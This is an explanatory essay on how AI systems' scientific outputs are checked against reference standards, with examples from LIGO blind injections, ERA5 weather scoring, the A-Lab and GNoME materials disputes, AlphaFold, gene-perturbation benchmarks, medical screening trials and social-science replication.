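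All of these checks start from a claim that someone has already chosen. Popper rejected the kind of inductive logic that Carnap was trying to build, but he, Carnap and Hempel all held that no rule could produce the hypothesis. Today's AI systems can produce hypotheses in large numbers without a person, but they do it using patterns learned from examples, not a rule that anyone could inspect and adopt as a standard. Deciding which of a thousand proposals should get the 200 plots still takes judgement, whether by a person or a model.

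The plan also doesn't show whether results from these riverbanks apply to riverbanks elsewhere. That depends on soil, climate and what the farmers would otherwise have grown. An ecologist may know which of those matter, and Norton would call that knowledge the licence for the generalisation. A form can include a line for stating the licence, but only someone who knows riverbanks can judge the answer.

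The auxiliary assumptions cause the most trouble when the claim fails. Suppose the difference is only three points, and the system that made the claim attributes this to a drought. If the plan listed drought as a reason to repeat the survey, and set the rainfall below which it applies, the matter is settled. If it didn't, someone has to decide whether the drought is a real explanation, as Neptune was for the irregularities in Uranus's orbit, or an excuse. A standard can require the system to predict a larger difference in a wet year, and require someone to test that prediction.

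## Measurements as the reference in physics, weather forecasting and materials science

In the physical sciences, the reference standard is usually an instrument reading. Converting a reading into a distance, a temperature or a crystal structure requires a theory of how the instrument works, and often a computer model as well. If an AI system relies on the same theory or model, its output can match the reference because both contain the same mistake. Anyone checking the system's claims therefore has to find out which assumptions it shares with the reference.

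### Planted signals in physics

Physicists check an instrument by using it to measure something whose value they already know, such as a standard weight on a balance. LIGO, a US observatory, detects gravitational waves, which are tiny distortions of space caused by events such as the merger of two black holes. Physicists have no standard gravitational wave to test it with, so the LIGO team imitates one by pushing the detectors' mirrors, then checks whether the software finds the signal and measures it correctly.

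*Validating gravitational-wave detections* (2016) describes such tests after LIGO's first detections. In one test that imitated the first real wave, the software measured signal-to-noise ratios of 16.1 and 10.9 at the two sites, while the team expected 22.1 and 13.4. A loud burst of noise in Louisiana just after the planted signal caused the shortfall. With a real wave, the team would have had no expected values to compare with the measured ones.

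In these tests the analysts know that a signal is there, but in a blind injection a few colleagues secretly plant one or plant nothing. Slides from the LIGO Scientific Collaboration describe an earlier run in which the number of planted signals was drawn at random with an average of one, which left a 37% chance of none. Analysts who found something therefore couldn't assume it was fake. A talk by LIGO (2017) called this the genius of the method, because it gave each scientist a reason to doubt whatever they already believed.

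The best-known case began on 16 September 2010, when LIGO and the Virgo detector in Italy recorded what looked like the rising "chirp" of two dense objects spiralling together. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo’s search for gravitational waves* describes what followed. The scientists on duty alerted telescopes, which found no matching flash. Other teams looked for faults in the instruments and calculated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years. The collaborations wrote a paper announcing the discovery. A separate committee reviewed the work, and everyone voted that the paper was ready. On 14 March 2011, in front of about 300 people, they opened an envelope and learned that the signal had been added deliberately.

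The exercise tested the whole chain, from the mirrors to the vote, and exposed differences between methods. A second search looked for any short disturbance shared by the detectors. By its estimate, noise would produce an event like this one every 3.3 years. Hayama (2011) gives the threshold for that search as 8 years, so the event did not count as a detection.

The reference values in the envelope did not match the analysts' results. The analysts had concluded that two black holes had merged in the direction of the constellation Canis Major, but the planted signal was supposed to represent a neutron star and a black hole somewhere else. The injection team had used old software with an outdated wave formula and a wrong sign in the data for one detector. Once the analysts allowed for both errors, they recovered the intended values.

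If the analysts had used the same outdated formula, their masses would probably have matched the envelope and nobody would have noticed the problem. A planted signal tests whether an analysis can recover a known signal. It can't show that gravitational waves exist, that real black holes produce waves of that shape, or that the search would catch a kind of signal nobody thought to plant. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) reports that nothing above the noise remained once the team removed the planted signal.

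Teams that plant test signals also have to keep good records. *GW070605* (2026) reports that a modern search program found an unreported event in data from LIGO's fifth science run. Earlier programs had missed it because they required a match in at least two detectors. The detector's auxiliary channels showed that the event was an undocumented blind injection. Without those channels, it could have been mistaken for a discovery.

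Planted signals can also be used to test learned systems. In a 2022 challenge, Marlin Schäfer and colleagues hid simulated black-hole mergers in a month of data and ran six search programs on it, four of them learned systems. In simulated noise, the best learned system could detect mergers out to 95% of the distance the standard method reached. In real detector noise, the best one reached 70%. The systems relied on the assumption that noise is well behaved, which was true of the simulated noise but not of the real noise.

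### Weather forecasts and the ERA5 reanalysis

Weather stations are dense in some countries and almost absent over the oceans, but a global forecast gives a value for every point on a grid. To score the whole forecast, researchers need a reference with no gaps. They usually use ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather (called a reanalysis) produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

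ECMWF makes a reanalysis by repeating one cycle through the historical record. A physical model of the atmosphere starts from the last estimate and produces a short forecast. The system compares this forecast with readings from stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites for the same hours. It then adjusts the estimate to fit both, giving more weight to whichever source usually has smaller errors. The next cycle starts from the adjusted estimate.

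A single temperature shows how the weighting works. Suppose the model gives 20°C with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a station reads 23°C with a typical error of 1 degree. If the errors are independent, the best weights are 1/2² for the model and 1/1² for the station:

(20 × 0.25 + 23 × 1) / (0.25 + 1) = 22.4°C

In this example, the station's reading has more weight than the model's 20°C. Where there are no observations nearby, the value stays close to the model's, but it appears in ERA5 in the same format as a value based on a nearby station. The real system solves for millions of linked values at once, so a reading in one place also changes the estimates around it.

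Most AI weather models were trained on ERA5, and researchers often use it both to start the models' forecasts and to score them. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2025) used it for both purposes, as did *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (November 2026). Testing on later years keeps the test data out of training, but it doesn't remove errors that persist from year to year. If ERA5 is always one degree too warm in a certain valley, a model trained on it learns that error and isn't penalized for it, while a physical model that predicts the valley's temperature correctly is scored as one degree off.

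*MAUSAM* (2025) scored AI forecasts of the South Asian monsoon against both ERA5 and 458 ground stations in India. The average error was 15–45% larger against the stations, depending on the variable. For forecasts 15 days ahead, the two errors differed by a factor of about two.

Some of that gap would exist whatever the models were trained on, because a station, like those on the Greenland ice, measures one spot, while an ERA5 value describes a grid cell more than 25 kilometres across. The models also tended to agree best with the data they had learned from, which is a stronger sign of shared assumptions. Most were closest to ERA5, but Microsoft's Aurora, trained on sixteen kinds of model output, was closest to HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast. Google DeepMind's GraphCast was closest to ERA5 for the first day and to HRES after that, probably because its developers had fine-tuned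 it on five years of HRES data.

A second reanalysis-like reference helps only if its errors differ enough from those of the first. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) repeated part of its comparison using the analyses that ECMWF makes for its daily forecasts as the reference, and the results were broadly the same. But those analyses come from a newer version of the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), the model behind ERA5, so the two references can share errors with each other and with the IFS forecasts, which are the AI models' main competitor.

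The choice of reference matters most for extremes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) found that the ranking of AI models and the IFS on record temperatures depended partly on whether the reference was ERA5 or ECMWF's operational analysis. To resolve this, the paper compared the forecasts with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if it didn't). For records three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 scored 10% better than the IFS, and a second AI model, WeatherGen, scored 7% better.

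Both AI models still missed many records. Each model produces a set of forecasts to express its uncertainty, and 50–52% of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the AI models' sets, compared with 62–63% for the IFS. The AI models therefore passed this test against a reference they had not trained on directly.

The stations are not completely independent of the other references, because ECMWF feeds their readings into both of its analyses. A reading taken after the forecast is still a valid check on it. But the test covers places where ERA5 had observations to correct it, so a good score there is weak evidence of accuracy over ocean where ERA5 relies mostly on its model.

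The same caution applies to individual variables. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) compared AI climate models trained on ERA5 data for 1979–2014 and scored them against ERA5, including over a test period of 2015–2024. It acknowledges that observations only weakly constrain ERA5's surface precipitation and some of its climate trends. An AI model that matches ERA5's rainfall may therefore have learned how the IFS simulates rain. Rain gauges are a better reference for checking whether the model predicts actual rainfall.

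### The A-Lab dispute

Chemists identify a crystalline powder by X-ray diffraction. The powder scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, which depend on the distances between layers of atoms, and the intensity at each angle depends on which atoms sit where. In Rietveld refinement, the chemist proposes a structure, computes the pattern it would give and adjusts its details until the computed pattern fits the measured one. The structure is therefore an inference from the measured pattern, and several structures may fit.

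Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023) that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of computed crystals, and were missing from the main database of measured crystals. Robots mixed the ingredients, heated them for four hours and took an eight-minute X-ray scan of the product. A neural network identified the compounds in each scan, and a second program refined the analysis. The lab counted a target as made if it formed more than half of the product.

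The lab had no measured patterns for its targets, so it simulated them from the computed structures, which were all ordered. In an ordered crystal containing magnesium and nickel, for example, each metal has its own positions, while in a disordered one the two are scattered at random over a shared set. Standard calculations can't put a quarter of a nickel atom in one position, so the Materials Project lists only ordered versions. A compound that chemists have known for decades in its disordered form can therefore appear in the database as an ordered crystal that nobody has made.

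X-ray diffraction often can't distinguish the ordered and disordered forms of a compound. The atoms occupy nearly the same positions in both, so the main peaks coincide. Order usually adds a few weak peaks or changes the heights of others, but these differences nearly vanish if the two metals have similar numbers of electrons, because they then scatter X-rays almost equally.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new material. They sorted the problems they found in the 36 compounds that the lab had classed as full successes, two of which were made with human help. A compound could have more than one problem.

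| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit was too poor to support the claimed structure or purity | 18 |
| The refinement used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed the predicted order, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The compound was correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

One of the 24 is Mg₃NiO₄. The predicted ordered crystal would give a peak near 21°, but the measured pattern has no peak there. The size of the crystal's repeating unit also points to a known material, a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide that chemists have studied for years. The unit measures 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide, 4.172 in pure nickel oxide and 4.203 in the A-Lab's sample. The sample's value is about a quarter of the way from the first to the second, as it should be for a mixture with one nickel atom for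 every three magnesium atoms.

The peak that would reveal order in MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ lies at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10° and so missed it. Five other targets were ordered versions of lead antimony compounds that chemists had described in the 1980s.

Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they don't present their own fits as final. Their main objection, which doesn't depend on the exact fits, is that the A-Lab tested whether the new compound could explain the pattern but not whether known compounds could explain it equally well. In the terms used earlier, the lab had no null model. By Leeman and colleagues' count, it made three of its 58 targets (5%) as predicted, and other chemists had already reported all three.

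Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, answered the first criticisms in December 2023. Chemistry World (2024) reports that he posted more data to show that the lab had made the compounds. He accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

In *Author Correction*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say they meant "new" as new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They changed the original title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, to refer to "inorganic materials" instead. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes. After refining the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of these and called four inconclusive. Reviewers checked this work. The corrected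 paper claims success for 36 of 57 targets, although its one-sentence summary still gives 41 novel compounds from 58.

The two sides now agree that the lab's results don't establish new materials. They still disagree about what the lab made, largely because they define success differently. The corrected paper counts a disordered version of a target as a success if it keeps the crystal structure and overall composition. Leeman and colleagues reject this because order can change a compound's magnetic and electrical properties. The figure of 36 of 57 is the relevant one for someone who wants a recipe for a given composition. Someone who wants the properties computed for the ordered crystal needs evidence of order, which the patterns don't provide for most targets.

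Some of the same researchers have since built Dara (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025), a program that looks for rival explanations. It searches through combinations of known compounds, refines the promising ones and reports every combination that fits well. If a chemist hopes to have made a single mixed crystal, Dara can compare that explanation with the possibility that the sample is a simple blend of the ingredients.

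They tested Dara in two ways. First they mixed two or three commercial powders in 20 combinations, so they knew what each sample contained. On eight-minute scans, Dara identified all 20 correctly, and Jade, a widely used commercial program, identified 18. The team still had to decide how to score one mixture, in which both programs found about 3% of an extra compound that may have formed during mixing. They left that compound out of the scoring.

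The second test used the products of 20 reactions, whose contents nobody knew for certain. An expert accounted for every peak in 16 patterns, Dara in 15 and Jade in 7. But the expert had seen Dara's suggestions, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than the results of the first test. An explanation that accounts for every peak can also be wrong. For one product, two compounds with different ratios of manganese to chromium fitted the pattern almost equally well.

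X-ray patterns alone can't settle such cases because they reveal little about composition. Leeman and colleagues recommend also measuring which elements a sample contains, for instance from the X-rays it gives off under an electron beam. A mixture can give a misleading average, so the chemist may have to purify the sample first. Unexplained peaks remain a problem for newer tools too. *Automated multiphase identification and refinement in powder diffraction using mismatch-tolerant machine learning* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether such peaks come from a new phenomenon or from contamination.

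### What "stable" means for GNoME's crystals

Google DeepMind's GNoME, a machine-learning system for proposing crystals, raised the same difficulty on a larger scale. In 2023 DeepMind announced 2.2 million predicted structures and listed about 380,000 of them as the most stable. It judged stability by computed energy. A crystal counts as stable if no combination of competing compounds with the same overall composition has a lower calculated energy at absolute zero.

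GNoME did well by this standard, since the calculation confirmed more than 80% of the structures that its final version predicted to be stable. But GNoME was trained on the results of such calculations, so the test shows that it can predict their outcome, not whether a crystal can exist in a laboratory.

In one A-Lab failure, calculation and experiment disagreed. The lab tried to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆, which was stable according to the calculations, but got LaMnO₃ every time. The calculations put LaMnO₃ far above the stability limit, by 120 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom, although chemists have often made it. With a realistic energy for LaMnO₃, La₅Mn₅O₁₆ would have been classed as unstable. An error in the calculated energy of one compound can therefore change whether competing compounds are predicted to be stable.

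Working at absolute zero also leaves out the effect of heat, which favours disorder. For a random mixture in which a fraction *x* of the metal atoms are nickel, the standard formula for disorder's energy advantage is −*kT* [*x* ln *x* + (1 − *x*) ln (1 − *x*)] per metal atom, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. For Mg₃NiO₄, where *x* is 1/4, the formula gives about 62 meV per metal atom at 1,000°C, or 31 meV per atom when the oxygen is included. The A-Lab accepted targets whose computed energy was within 10 meV per atom of the stability limit, so the omitted term can be larger than the margin used to choose which crystals to try. Leeman and colleagues point out that DeepMind's paper on GNoME doesn't mention this kind of disorder.

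Two other critics, the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, examined part of the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were novel, credible and useful at once. DeepMind stood by its claims.

According to *From prediction to realization*, chemists had made several hundred of the millions of crystals that AI systems had predicted to be stable. DeepMind used a 2021 copy of the database of measured crystals, so compounds that other laboratories reported later are a fair test of its predictions. We can't tell from these successes how many of the remaining predictions would fail.

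The A-Lab recorded its failures, but nearly all of its targets were near or below the stability limit, and within that narrow range Szymanski and colleagues saw no clear link between computed energy and success. To find out how well a "stable" label predicts whether a compound can be made, a laboratory would also have to try compounds calculated to be unstable, using the same recipes and effort, and compare how often each group forms.

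## The reference in biology, medicine and social science

Cells, patients and electorates always differ from one another in some way, whereas two samples of pure magnesium oxide have the same crystal structure. In the life and social sciences, a careful repeat of a measurement often gives a different result, so an AI system can disagree with the reference without being wrong. Before counting errors, a checker needs to know how much good references differ from each other.

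### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The usual reference for a predicted shape is a model in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive of structures that laboratories have worked out by experiment, most often X-ray crystallography.

A crystallographer grows a crystal of the protein and records how it scatters X-rays. The detector measures the strength of each scattered beam but not its phase, which is the position of the wave's peaks relative to those of the other beams. Calculating an electron density map, a three-dimensional picture of where the electrons are, requires both. The crystallographer therefore starts with approximate phases, often taken from a similar protein, and calculates a rough map. The crystallographer then builds a model of the protein's chain of atoms into the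 map and adjusts it until the scattering it would produce matches the measurements. The adjusted model gives better phases and a clearer map, and the cycle repeats.

A deposited crystal structure is therefore a fitted model, like the structures the A-Lab inferred from its powders. It is reliable where the density is sharp and partly guesswork where a loop of the chain moves. Because a model with thousands of adjustable coordinates can fit noise, crystallographers set aside some of the measured beams when fitting it. The mismatch between the model and these held-out beams, called the free *R* value, is usually between 0.15 and 0.30 for a published structure, and lower is better.

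The main test of prediction methods is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a contest held every two years. CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026) describes how it works. The organisers find laboratories that are about to solve a structure and publish only the amino-acid sequence. Research groups submit their models, and assessors compare these with the experimental coordinates once they are available. Nobody can have trained on the answer, because it isn't public when the groups submit their models.

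According to CASP, the contest's best methods first got the overall fold of most proteins right in 2018, and by 2020 many of their models rivalled experimental ones. For the 2024 round, *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* reports that at least one group got the fold right for every individual protein domain (a part of the chain that folds as a unit). One entry, described in *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction through MSA engineering*, included the right fold among its five models for each of the 84 domains, but its first choice had the right fold for only 82. The second figure is more relevant to a biologist who doesn't know the answer and has to pick a model.

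A correct fold can still have many atoms in the wrong place. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, tested Google DeepMind's AlphaFold against density maps instead of deposited models. This answers a common defence of AlphaFold, that the deposited model may be wrong where the two disagree. They took 102 structures deposited between December 2021 and May 2022, after AlphaFold's training data ended, and recalculated the maps without the deposited models.

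The correlation with the map averaged 0.56 for AlphaFold's predictions and 0.86 for the deposited models. Where the two differed, the deposited model mostly fitted the experimental data better. The team had used AlphaFold predictions to get the phases for the maps. That would tend to bias the maps towards AlphaFold, so it can't explain why AlphaFold did worse.

Some disagreement would be normal even between two experiments. To measure it, Terwilliger and colleagues compared 926 pairs of high-resolution structures, each pair showing the same protein crystallised in different arrangements. The table shows the error in the position of one central atom per amino acid, grouped by the confidence score that AlphaFold gives to each part of its prediction. For scale, the bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 ångströms long.

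| Compared with the deposited model | Median difference (ångströms) | Share more than 2 ångströms off |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, confidence above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| AlphaFold, confidence 80–90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| AlphaFold, confidence 70–80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| AlphaFold, confidence below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |
| A second crystal of the same protein | 0.3 | 5% |

Even AlphaFold's most confident predictions differed from the deposited model about twice as much as a second experiment did. About 7% of AlphaFold's side chains, the parts that distinguish one amino acid from another and often do the protein's chemical work, were clearly incompatible with the map, compared with 2% of those from the second crystals. A map doesn't always show whether a prediction is right. In one protein, the density broke off where the prediction differed from the deposited model, so the chain probably takes several shapes there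 and AlphaFold may have predicted one of them.

AlphaFold looks much better on looser tests. Crystallographers can take their first phases from a predicted structure if it is roughly right, usually to within about 1.5 ångströms. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that this worked for 208 of 215 structures, the same set from which Terwilliger and colleagues chose their 102. But a chemist designing a drug to fit a pocket in the protein might need the side chains to be right as well.

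AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can model other molecules bound to a protein, unlike the version Terwilliger and colleagues tested. At CASP16 it was slightly better than AlphaFold 2 on protein complexes, but *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) found that the advantage disappeared when AlphaFold 2 was allowed a very large number of attempts. Researchers still disagree about whether structure prediction is solved even for single chains. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* argues that it is not, because predictions are often poor for orphan proteins, which have no known relatives to learn from. CASP is also limited to proteins whose structures a laboratory can solve. The prediction season for CASP17 ended in September 2026, and the assessors planned to release their results just before a conference that opened on 30 November.

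### Switching genes off and on

Biologists can switch a gene off or make it more active, a change called a perturbation, and then count RNA molecules in thousands of single cells to see how other genes respond. An AI system that predicted the response correctly would save many experiments. The reference for checking a prediction is the average RNA profile of the cells that received the perturbation. This average is noisy because the experiment captures only a sample of each cell's RNA and the perturbation sometimes fails.

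For this purpose, several groups have built foundation models, which are large models trained on data from millions of cells and then adapted to particular tasks. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five of these and two other deep-learning models. In the first test, the models had to predict what happens when two genes become more active at once. The data covered 100 single genes and 124 pairs in a line of leukaemia cells. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and were scored on the other half.

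The simplest serious baseline was an additive rule, which needs no data on pairs of genes activated together. If activating gene A raises the log expression of a third gene by 1.0, and activating gene B raises it by 0.5, the rule predicts that activating both raises it by 1.5. All seven models had larger errors than the rule, measured across the 1,000 most highly expressed genes.

The additive rule is hard to beat because it is usually close to correct. The team found that a gene's response to a pair differed clearly from the sum in 5,035 of 124,000 possible cases, or about 4%. These exceptions, called genetic interactions, are what a biologist would most want a model to find. But none of the models found them better than a baseline that predicted no change from untreated cells. The models rarely predicted that two genes would reinforce each other, and those predictions were usually wrong.

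In the second test, the models had to predict the effects of single-gene perturbations that were absent from their training data. None of the deep models consistently beat a baseline that always predicted the average profile of the perturbed cells in the training data. A simple linear model did consistently beat that baseline when it had learned from perturbations in another cell line. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check the code, which makes errors in running the models less likely. They used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, and didn't remove perturbations that may have failed.

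Other researchers replied that the usual scores are misleading. Many perturbations stress cells and so cause some of the same changes, and a prediction that contains only these shared changes can score well. An invented example with two perturbations, X and Y, and three genes shows the problem. The numbers are changes in gene expression, and the error is the square root of the summed squared differences.

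| | Genes 1, 2, 3 after X | Genes 1, 2, 3 after Y | Error for each perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 4, 2, 0 | 4, 0, 2 | |
| Average profile | 4, 1, 1 | 4, 1, 1 | 1.4 |
| Model M | 2, 2, 0 | 2, 0, 2 | 2.0 |

The average profile has the lower error on this measure, but it predicts the same response to X and Y. Model M correctly predicts every difference between them and is wrong only about gene 1, which responds to both in the same way. A biologist looking for a way to raise gene 2 would learn to try X from model M but not from the average profile.

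*Plausibility Is Not Prediction* (2026) proposes scoring each gene separately, so a model has to rank which perturbations affect that gene. In the invented example, model M would pass this test for genes 2 and 3, and the average profile would do no better than chance. *Diversity by Design* (2025) gives more weight to the genes that respond most to a particular perturbation and measures changes from the average perturbed cell instead of from the untreated cell. With these corrections, the average profile scores no better than a null model, and models that capture specific effects rank highest.

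A new metric can have its own faults, so *Diversity by Design* also recommends scoring a duplicate of the experiment as if it were a prediction. The duplicate's score shows about how well a perfect model could do given the noise, much as the second crystals did for AlphaFold. *AmbiModBench* (2026) uses this idea to test metrics. It starts with the average profile for 490 perturbed genes and mixes in more and more of an independent replicate. A useful metric's score should rise steadily as the mixture gets closer to the real result. Another check shuffles the gene labels. Two of the metrics *AmbiModBench* examined compare only the overall distribution of changes, regardless of which gene each change belongs to, so shuffling the labels doesn't change their scores.

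Better metrics do not automatically favour the large models. In tests with *Systema*, a framework built to separate specific effects from shared ones, simple averages performed about as well as three established methods on ten datasets. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports a similar result on four datasets for the related task of predicting how a new group of cells responds to a known stimulus. However, the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* reports that foundation models do better on some metrics in several recent benchmarks, and describes the question as open. For now, a claim that a model "predicts perturbation effects" means little unless it names the metric and gives the scores of the average profile and of a replicate. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026)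 follows part of this practice by scoring its model and the average profile in the same way.

### Medicine

Researchers can check a diagnosis against a biopsy, the opinion of an expert panel, the patient's later medical history or an outcome such as pain or death. Each has a different weakness. A biopsy shows the tissue, but doctors take one only when something looks suspicious, so biopsies alone can't reveal the cases everyone missed. Later medical history reveals some of those cases, but it takes years to collect. Outcomes matter most to patients but depend on many things besides the disease.

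A biopsy also needs someone to interpret it. In a 2015 *JAMA* study by Joann Elmore and colleagues, 115 American pathologists each examined slides from 60 breast biopsies. The reference was the consensus of three experienced specialists. Overall, the pathologists agreed with the consensus 75% of the time, but agreement depended heavily on the diagnosis.

| Panel's diagnosis | Pathologists who agreed | Gave a more serious diagnosis | Gave a less serious diagnosis |
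|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, no abnormal cells | 87% | 13% | – |
| Atypia (abnormal cells, not cancer) | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| Cancer confined to the milk ducts | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% |

The three specialists had also disagreed with one another, and their separate diagnoses were unanimous for only 75% of cases before they discussed them. An AI system that agreed with the panel on half of the atypia cases would have a low score but would match the average pathologist. The study deliberately included many difficult biopsies, and Elmore's team later estimated that agreement would be about 92% for the mix of cases seen in ordinary practice. An accuracy figure therefore depends on the mix of cases as well as on the pathologist or AI system reading them.

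MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, shows how the choice of reference can change the apparent benefit. Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system scored the mammograms for risk, sent most of them to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. The team first published figures for cancers found at screening. Figures for interval cancers, which are found after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due, followed in *The Lancet* in 2026.

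| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, confirmed by biopsy | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers in the next two years | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers when biopsy was the reference. The benefit is much less certain when the reference is what happened over the next two years. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not worse than the standard method by this measure, and it did.

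Because women were randomly assigned, the two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Chance may explain part of the gap, but the rest are probably cancers in the control group that were still undiagnosed after two years. If the control group also had 420 cancers, standard reading found only 62% of them, not 73.8%. But some small cancers grow so slowly that they would never make a woman ill, and finding them leads to unnecessary treatment. Neither biopsies nor two years of follow-up can distinguish these cancers from harmful ones. Later screening rounds will help, but comparing deaths would take a decade or more.

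Patients' own reports are sometimes a better reference than expert judgment. In a 2021 *Nature Medicine* paper, Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a system on knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients said they had, rather than the severity grade a radiologist would give. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients. Radiologists' grades explained only 9% of this difference, while the system's predictions explained 43%. The X-rays therefore contained signs related to pain that the standard grading left out. If the team had scored the system against radiologists' grades, predictions that drew on those signs would have counted as errors.

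Delay is a particular problem for AI scientists. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Fang, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) point out that biomedical tests, unlike checks in mathematics, are slow and expensive and give only part of the answer. A system that proposes a new use for a drug may be several versions out of date before a trial shows whether the proposal was right.

### Social science

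Social scientists usually check a finding by replicating it, with either new participants or existing data that the first study didn't use. The largest recent effort of this kind is SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports the programme's attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Most of the new studies were large enough that they would almost certainly detect an effect of the original size.

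About half of the papers (49%) replicated, meaning the new study found a statistically significant effect with the same pattern. The median effect size, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

The "about half" figure depends on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions, and the success rate ranged from 29% to 75%. The highest rate came from pooling the old and new data and testing whether the combined effect was significant, which favours success because the original positive result counts as part of the evidence. The lowest came from checking whether the original effect fell within the replication's margin of error, a strict test that a replication can fail even if it finds a larger effect than the original.

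Two studies can also get different results without either being wrong. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study of political behaviour that used President Obama in its test. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president or, in another country, that country's leader. Obama is no longer in office and people's feelings about him have changed, so a new result might differ even if the original was correct for 2009. Which version counts as a replication depends on whether the original claim was about Obama, about presidents or about leaders in general. When an AI system states a finding about "people" without giving a place and a period, it is similarly unclear what would count as a replication.

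Chance also makes studies differ. The median values in SCORE were 206 participants and a correlation of 0.25 for original studies, and 545 participants and a correlation of 0.10 for replications. For a pair of studies with these values, the standard error of the difference is about 0.08, so the correlations are about 1.9 standard errors apart. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time, so a single such pair is weak evidence of a real difference. But the effect was smaller in the replication for 80% of the papers, and chance alone would make it smaller for only about half. Some shrinkage is expected because the programme selected only positive results, which are more likely to be overestimates. Weak original research and real differences between populations may account for the rest, but the overall rates don't show how much each contributed.

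Some uncertainty arises before anyone collects new data. In another part of SCORE, at least five independent analysts reanalysed the data behind each of 100 papers, making their own reasonable choices. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 74% of these analyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34% gave nearly the same effect size. A benchmark that uses published effect sizes as its answer key therefore reflects the original analysts' choices as well as facts about people.

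Language models can now predict the results of some social experiments without using any participants. For *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and about 119,000 participants. A typical experiment shows people one of several messages and asks for their opinion. The team described imaginary respondents to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and asked how each would answer after reading each message. The predicted effect was the difference between the average answers to two messages.

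The predictions correlated strongly with the measured effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. The model could have read the published results during training (leakage), so the team looked separately at studies that had not been published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended. The correlation remained high. In a 2024 working paper on an earlier version of the archive, it was 0.85 overall and 0.90 for the unpublished studies, so memory of the results can't be the main explanation. The model may still have drawn on older studies of similar messages, but a human forecaster would do that too.

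Another way to detect leakage is to give the same questions to model versions trained before and after the results appeared. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* does this with data from 125 countries. If the results had leaked into the training data, the later versions should have smaller errors. A lack of improvement would be evidence against leakage, but an improvement would not prove it, because newer models tend to be better in general.

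Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still get their sizes wrong. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary on the study that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is double the real effect. A campaign could still use these predictions to pick the best message, but a researcher who used them to plan an experiment would recruit about a quarter of the people needed, because halving the effect quadruples the required sample.

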